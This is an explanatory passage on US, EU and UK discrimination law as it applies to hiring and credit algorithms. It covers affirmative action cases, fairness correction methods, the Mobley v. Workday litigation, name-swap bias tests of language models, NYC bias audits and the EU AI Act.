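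The four dissenting justices would have accepted "good cause" as sufficient justification for the city's decision. The majority assured the city that it could safely use the results, because discarding them would have made it liable to the successful candidates. But in 2011 a federal appeals court let a Black firefighter challenge the 60/40 weighting.

### Voluntary preferences at work

Title VII allows some deliberate preferences based on race or sex. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), an aluminium plant in Louisiana had almost no Black skilled workers, although Black people made up 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union reserved half the places on a new training programme for Black workers, and the Supreme Court allowed it. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California agency with no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs had an affirmative action plan, under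 which it promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man who scored 75. The Court upheld the plan because it addressed an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, and because sex was only one of several factors.

An employer would struggle to build the approach allowed in *Johnson* into a model. A manager can treat sex as one consideration among many without saying how much it counts, but in a model the employer would have to give it a numerical weight. If that weight changes a test score, it violates the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by sex.

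University admissions law used to pose the same difficulty. As Xiang and Raji explain, universities could not use racial quotas or award points for race, but could consider race as one factor in a holistic judgement, which rewarded them for being vague. Ho and Xiang concluded in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that such case law was fundamentally incompatible with algorithmic fairness methods. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court removed this holistic use of race too, holding that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because places are limited, giving some applicants an advantage because of their race disadvantages others.

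*SFFA* concerned universities, but lawyers expected it to make employers more cautious (HR Dive, 2026). On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines, which had supported voluntary affirmative action by employers. It said the guidelines contradicted both Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). The vote does not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson* (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026).

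According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Title VII preserves that defence for actions an employer took while the guidelines were in force, so the change mainly affects decisions made after July 6, when the rescission took effect.

### Special purpose credit programmes

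US credit law has its own exception for helping disadvantaged groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a for-profit lender run a special purpose credit programme to meet "special social needs", if the programme follows the CFPB's rules. Until July 2026, a lender could reserve such a programme for people of a particular race or sex. The lender needed a written plan and had to show that those people probably would not get credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms.

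The hypothetical lender might have used this exception to lend to some of B's low scorers. It would have been a poor fit for the whole 60% plan, because a programme for lending to people in B does not justify refusing ordinary loans to high scorers in A.

The CFPB rule that removed the effects test also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that it is no longer enough to show that borrowers would probably be refused or would get worse terms. NCLC says the rule practically eliminates for-profit programmes for underserved groups. That is a fair description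 of programmes based on race or sex, but a lender can still base one on low income or a thin credit history. The new limits on using protected characteristics do not apply to non-profit programmes or those authorised by federal or state law.

### Positive action in the EU and the UK

EU law permits positive action but does not require it. The German city of Bremen gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented, and in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule under which a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

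Separate cut-offs resemble the Bremen rule because both apply automatically, regardless of individual circumstances. The 60% plan goes further, since it puts people with a 40% chance of repaying ahead of people with a 90% chance. Weerts and colleagues compare making such methods lawful to walking a tightrope.

They also point out that some fairness methods equalise results by making the better-off group worse off. The Court of Justice rejected that kind of remedy in *Cresco* (2019), a case about an Austrian law that gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. The Court held that, until the legislature changed the law, employers had to offer the holiday to other workers too, not take it away from those who had it. A lender that refuses 200 good borrowers in A to improve its figures is doing much the same as an employer that takes the holiday away.

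Section 159 of the UK's Equality Act, which covers positive action in recruitment and promotion, lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group, but only over someone "as qualified", and not as a general policy. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed an interview. A hiring model that sorts applicants into "high" and "low" can lead an employer to make the same mistake, because a more detailed score would show differences among applicants with the same label.

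Section 158 covers other fields, including services such as lending. It allows proportionate action to help a group overcome a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court relied on it to uphold a housing charity's policy of letting its homes almost entirely to Orthodox Jewish families, who faced poverty, overcrowding and antisemitism. A British lender therefore has more freedom than an American one to run a programme for a particular ethnic group. It would still have to show that the programme was proportionate, which would be difficult if 120 of the 200 extra borrowers were likely to default.

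### How many corrections *Ricci* prevents

Joshua Kroll and colleagues concluded that *Ricci* might prevent developers from correcting an algorithm's bias after the fact. If a company finds that its hiring model recommends few Black applicants and retrains it until the numbers improve, it has checked the results by race and changed them because of what it saw, as New Haven did. Few companies could show a strong basis in evidence for the change, because they seldom know whether a court would find the original model unlawful.

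Pauline Kim and Richard Primus read the case more narrowly. In Xiang and Raji's summary of this view, the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing heavily influenced the Court, and most people assessed by an algorithm have made no such investment. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, adds that no single correct model exists before developers consider race, since equally good models select different applicants. An applicant therefore can't assume they were entitled to the uncorrected model's decision.

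This reading is persuasive when a company retrains a model before the next round of hiring. It is weaker when the company has already ranked its applicants and reruns the model because it dislikes the ranking. Kennedy also began from the premise that a race-based decision is unlawful without a valid defence, and treated the firefighters' investment as making the injury worse, so a later court could apply that premise to people who had invested nothing.

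Kim also argues that many corrections are not discrimination. If a company removes an input that has no predictive value and disadvantages Black applicants, it has removed an arbitrary obstacle for everyone. She criticises scholars who assume that every race-aware model needs a special justification. One is Bent, whose *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) asks whether an employer may give a model data on race to counteract the disparate impact it would otherwise have. He treats such a model as discriminatory at first sight and defends it under the affirmative-action cases. Because *Weber* remains binding, employers could use his defence if a court rejected Kim's argument. But they would have to meet that case's conditions, and they could lose the defence if the Supreme Court overruled it.

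Ho and Xiang look to government contracts instead. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that courts have long allowed explicit racial and gender preferences there, such as contracts set aside for minority-owned firms. These cases suit algorithms better than the old admissions cases because courts accept numbers in them, as long as the numbers reflect documented discrimination. If a public lender could show that its own past discrimination caused 5 points of the 20-point difference in repayment between A and B, it would have an argument for correcting those 5 points. Such a figure would be very hard to prove, and *SFFA* has since made courts less receptive to racial preferences of any kind.

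Deborah Hellman distinguishes using race to make better predictions from favoring people of one race. Suppose frequent moves predict default in group A, but in group B they mostly reflect landlords' discrimination and predict nothing. A model that uses the applicant's group could count moves for A and ignore them for B. It would apply the same standard to everyone, the chance of repayment, and be right more often. This differs morally from giving B a lower cut-off. But the model would still treat two people with identical files differently because of their group, and the employer in *Manhart* lost even though its averages were accurate. Hellman's argument also can't justify the 60% plan, because in the lending example the score is already equally reliable for both groups.

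### Using the characteristic only in training

Some researchers have looked for a compromise, in which a model learns from data that include the protected characteristic but has no access to it when making decisions. Lipton and colleagues call this a disparate learning process. It satisfies the technical rule against using the characteristic as an input. They studied its effects on individuals.

The researchers first invented a company that had hired people purely on work experience. On average, men had 11 years' experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. An ordinary model trained on these records selected far more men than women. The researchers then applied a published method that penalises the link between sex and the decision. It nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they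 would otherwise have got, and some less experienced men with long hair gained jobs.

The same thing happened with the records of about 9,000 real applicants for a master's degree in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. They trained models on half the data and tested them on the rest. The corrected model rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that the correction favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning, so a woman applying to study machine learning could be rejected because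 of a correction meant to help women.

Separate cut-offs did slightly better at the same accuracy, raising the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78. The training method also reached 0.78, but could go no higher. Separate cut-offs could bring the ratio close to 1 with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The gap between the methods was larger in some public datasets. In one used to predict who earned more than $50,000, the training method left the ratio at 0.29, while separate cut-offs reached 0.53 with the same accuracy. In a marketing dataset, however, both methods roughly equalised the rates.

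These results come from one training method, and newer methods might do better, but the legal problem is more general. If the other inputs reveal an applicant's group, a powerful enough model can infer it and in effect apply a separate cut-off to each group without receiving the characteristic. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less suspect than one that uses the characteristic openly. A court may still find the hidden version easier to accept because everyone faces the same rule, though the women with short hair would have little reason to prefer it.

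### Choosing the model with the smaller gap

The lender's other model, which approves 740 people in A and 460 in B, has the same defaults and profit as the original. Choosing it looks race-neutral because neither model takes the applicant's group into account, but the lender would be choosing it because it approves more people in B. It also approves 60 fewer people in A.

Justice Scalia made the best argument against this choice in his *Ricci* concurrence. He thought an employer that deliberately designed its hiring practices to achieve the same end as a racial quota would still discriminate, "just one step up the chain". The CFPB now takes a related view of credit. Its rule treats neutral criteria as discriminatory if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them to advantage people because of that characteristic. In its 2026 opinion on disparate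 impact, the Justice Department shares Scalia's worry that employers will manage their results by race.

But US courts have usually distinguished between adopting a rule while knowing its racial effects and adopting it in order to harm a group. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a process that did not reveal applicants' race. The board wanted a more diverse school, and Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. An employer can also argue that Title VII makes it liable for refusing a suitable alternative with less disparate impact, so adopting that alternative should not be unlawful too.

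The choice is easiest to defend when the models perform equally well and the lender chooses before launch. It is harder to defend if the lender accepts lower profits to reach a target rate for each group, or adds an input mainly because people in B tend to have it. A car lender is also in a weaker position than an employer, because the CFPB has removed the effects test and the lender can no longer say it was trying to comply with that test.

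## What a claimant must prove and what an audit can show

An applicant whom the invented lender refuses knows about one refusal, while the lender has records of all 800. In a lawsuit, a named person challenges a named practice, usually starting with very little of the defendant's data. An analyst conducting an audit runs a system on a dataset and measures how it treats each group, often without knowing of anyone it has harmed. Lawsuits over hiring software remain rare. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) mentions two explanations from experts: many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, and such cases are complicated to bring.

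### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and he says he was rejected for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

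Workday argued that the statutes cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. A spreadsheet vendor would not become an agent if an employer used its product to sort applicants by birth date, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool would not know this, so without agent liability apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

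Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the software could infer his race and age from his college and graduation year, but he had alleged only that Workday knew about its tools' effects, and knowledge of a disparity does not amount to intent. His disparate-impact claims survived because the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, made a disparity plausible.

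That is a low standard, and 100 rejections would prove little at trial. The plaintiffs count 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. If each application independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of receiving no offers. If the applicant's chance were 3% each time, the figure would be about 1 in 21. Neither calculation compares one group with another.

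In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) limits this "collective" to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. They did not have to show that they were qualified. Having to compete on unequal terms is enough of an injury for someone who wants a court to stop the practice, though individuals seeking damages may have to prove more.

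The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The claimants have continued their suit, which does not depend on the agency's theory of disparate impact remaining federal policy.

### The rulings of 2026

According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, relying on two appeals courts whose rulings do not bind judges in California. Judge Lin allowed the claim. On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

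On June 22 Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California law. Workday had argued that the law did not protect people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state, but she held that the company could be liable for what it allegedly did at its California headquarters. The plaintiffs could also proceed with a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability or illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

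The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to represent wider classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people, that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that employers configure the features and make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates.

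### Which statistics the claimants need

The claimants need more data at each stage, and they hold less of it themselves:

| Stage | What they must show | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | A disparity is plausible | Their own applications and rejections | Claimants |
| Preliminary collective | One practice plausibly affected everyone | Sworn accounts, descriptions of the software | Claimants and Workday |
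| Final decision on the collective and classes | The members' claims have enough in common | Each employer's settings, each applicant's score | Workday, partly subject to customers' consent or a court order |
| Trial on disparate impact | The software caused a significant gap | Scores and results by group | Workday and employers, though some group data may not exist |
| Damages | A particular person lost out | Qualifications and competing applications | Mostly employers |

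Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert therefore did not analyse age. The court suggested graduation year as a substitute. Someone who graduated in 1995 is almost certainly over 40, but someone who graduated in 2015 might be 33 or 60. Using graduation year would therefore place some older applicants in the younger group, which would usually shrink the measured gap between the groups.

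Causation is harder. According to Workday, the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This weakens the individual stories as evidence, but the difference between employers could also provide a test. Suppose employers that adopted a feature had interviewed 16% of younger and 10% of older applicants beforehand, and 18% and 8% afterwards. Their gap grew from 6 points to 10. If the gap at other employers grew from 6 points to 7 over the same period, the estimated effect of the feature is

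(10 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 3 percentage points

The estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have changed equally at both sets of employers. It also requires dates, settings and results from hundreds of companies.

A Workday spokesperson told Reuters that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. On June 1, however, Lin ruled that attorney–client privilege protects the bias-testing data the plaintiffs had requested. The privilege lets companies investigate problems frankly with their lawyers, but here it also means that the plaintiffs must reconstruct measurements Workday has already made. A company would normally have to disclose privileged tests if it wanted to rely on them at trial.

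Even if the claimants prove an impact, the defendant can still justify the practice. For race and sex, the defence is business necessity. For age, US law requires only that the practice rest on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show.

### When the defendant has to explain

European claimants must also present some facts first, but an opaque system can make their case easier. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements under a system that workers could not understand, and women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The Court of Justice held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning suits a model whose scores nobody outside the company can explain.

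The rule does not give rejected applicants a right to see the file. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German software company. The company rejected her without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The Court held in *Meister* (2012) that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could treat a complete refusal to disclose it as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

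British courts require more than a series of rejections. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs at the company. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him because he had not proved facts that could support a finding of discrimination, and it did not have to draw a conclusion from the employer's failure to call the people who had rejected him as witnesses. Mr Efobi's case had reached a full hearing, whereas Mobley needed only plausible allegations to start collecting evidence.

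The decisions on Meta's job advertising show how an outsider's audit can supply the missing facts. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for jobs without asking Meta to target either sex. In its British test in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. This suggested that Meta's delivery system had caused the imbalance.

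Global Witness and women's rights organisations then complained to equality bodies about similar results in the Netherlands and France. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements and had not justified the difference. The French Defender of Rights found indirect sex discrimination that October. The complainants did not have to identify a woman who would have become a mechanic if she had seen the advertisement. Neither equality body can issue a binding judgment in such a case, so a court would still have to enforce the law against Meta.

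A defendant can also rebut the presumption. In the case of the Dutch student whose face the exam software had trouble detecting, the Institute's final decision in October 2023 largely favoured the university. The university used records of her exams to show that her skin colour had probably not caused the problem, although the Institute found that the university had handled her complaint badly. The interim decision had shifted the duty to produce those records from the student to the university, which could get them.

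### What a refused borrower can find out

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

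The company cannot withhold information just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the applicant's rights against the company's. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), extended the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to a credit agency's score when a lender relies heavily on it. A lender and an agency therefore cannot easily avoid those rules by dividing the work between them.

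US law has required reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, a lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. After a refusal, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary suggests that a lender using a scoring system can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. The lender must report a main reason even if its link to repayment seems unclear.

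Suppose the invented lender refuses someone in group B largely because they have been in their job for five years. In the US, the lender may write "length of employment" without explaining whether five years was too short or how much it mattered. In the EU, a useful explanation might be that six years would have produced a high score. The EU explanation is more helpful for correcting an error or planning another application. But neither explanation shows the gap in approval rates between the groups, which the applicant would need for an indirect discrimination claim. A list of reasons can expose a direct use of sex or language, as in the Finnish case, and may point to a suspicious proxy. Somebody has to collect results from many applicants to find a gap between groups.

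Mortgages are an exception in the United States. Federal law makes many lenders publish data on individual applications, including race, sex and the decision, so outsiders can compare approval rates. The public files leave out credit scores, which lenders routinely cite to explain differences in those rates.

### Name-swapping tests on language models

An auditor can test a language model without records from employers by giving it the same CV under different names. Researchers borrowed this design from older studies that sent fictitious applications to human recruiters. The results depend on the model and the task.

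Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in 11%. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five chatbot models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied qualifications and names. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower than white men. At a given cut-off, the differences could change a candidate's chance of selection by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

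David Rozado (2025) asked 22 language models to choose between two CVs for each of 70 professions, then swapped the male and female names and repeated the test. Across 30,800 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time and the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time, so order had a larger effect than sex. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found little bias in simple tests. When they added details such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

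These findings best fit a claim of direct discrimination because only the name changed. If an employer's own system rejected a man's CV but accepted it under a woman's name, the man would have strong evidence in Britain or the EU. In the US, he would still have to connect the result to someone's intent, unless a court treated the model's use of sex as the employer's own.

Name-swap experiments provide less evidence of indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Suppose a model selects 50% of white men and 47% of Black men with the same qualifications. The impact ratio is 0.94, and with 10,000 applicants in each group z is about 4.2, so a US court might find the gap significant. But real applicants also differ in their qualifications, colleges and career breaks. A name swap holds these constant, so it cannot measure their effect, such as that of "Morehouse College" or a gap in employment.

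A claimant would also have to show that the employer used the same model with similar instructions. Companies replace models quickly, and most of those in the 2025 studies are already old. An employer may add that a person made the final choice. Wilson et al. (2025) tested how much protection this offers by giving 528 people recommendations from a simulated AI while they chose between candidates. Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no biased advice, but followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time when they did. The experiment used volunteers, not recruiters, but it supports the argument in *Mobley* that software can take part in a decision without making it alone.

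### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. Under this law, an employer may continue using a tool even if its published impact ratio is very low.

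For a tool that produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This count can miss the gap that affects applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores belong to 16 men and 4 women. The impact ratio in the audit is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio is 0.25. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, which can hide a disparity at one of them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen people out.

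In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, which gives those with unfavourable ratios a way to avoid publishing them.

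Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has done little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years.

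A published audit could still help a claimant. A low ratio for Black women would give the claimant a reason to request the underlying data, and might support the first step of a disparate-impact claim if the audit covered the employer's actual cut-off. A good ratio would be of limited help to the employer, because it would not settle whether the tool treats a particular applicant unlawfully.

### What the EU AI Act will add

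From December 2, 2027, the AI Act will impose duties on providers of high-risk systems, including most hiring and credit-scoring tools. A provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must represent the people customers will use the system on. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs become training data.

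The provider must document how it measured potentially discriminatory effects and, where appropriate, tell customers how well the system performs for particular groups. Companies that use the system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Lenders must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it to judge creditworthiness, but most private employers don't have to make such an assessment.

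None of this requires equal selection rates, equal error rates or any other particular measure. For hiring and credit systems, providers generally check their own compliance, and most of the documentation goes to authorities, not to applicants. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it when their work requires it. The Act may therefore matter more for the records it requires than for any standard of fairness it sets. A claimant who reaches an equality body, or persuades a court to order disclosure, would have specific records to request.

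### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager may not know why one applicant seemed better than another, or may lie about it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the label, the training data and the candidates' inputs, then change one input and run the model again. The paper acknowledges that this depends on rules that make companies keep these materials and let investigators see them.

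Small disparities are easier to detect in a hiring model than in employers' replies to applications. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. A researcher would need roughly 6,500 independent applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at one employer. An auditor with access to a hiring model could run that many CVs in an afternoon, and would need fewer if each CV were tested under both names.

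An outsider without access has no such advantage and must still send fictitious applications. A model may also be harder to examine than a manager in some respects. Lawyers can ask a manager about a remark or find an incriminating email, but they have no comparable statement to quote when a disparity is spread across thousands of weights. If the company has replaced the model, rerunning it may be impossible.

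Kleinberg and his co-authors are right about what an investigator can do with access to the system. But a rejected applicant benefits only if somebody preserves the system and the applicant can obtain the evidence. More than three years after Mobley sued Workday, his side had an expert but no data on age, and Workday's own bias tests were privileged.
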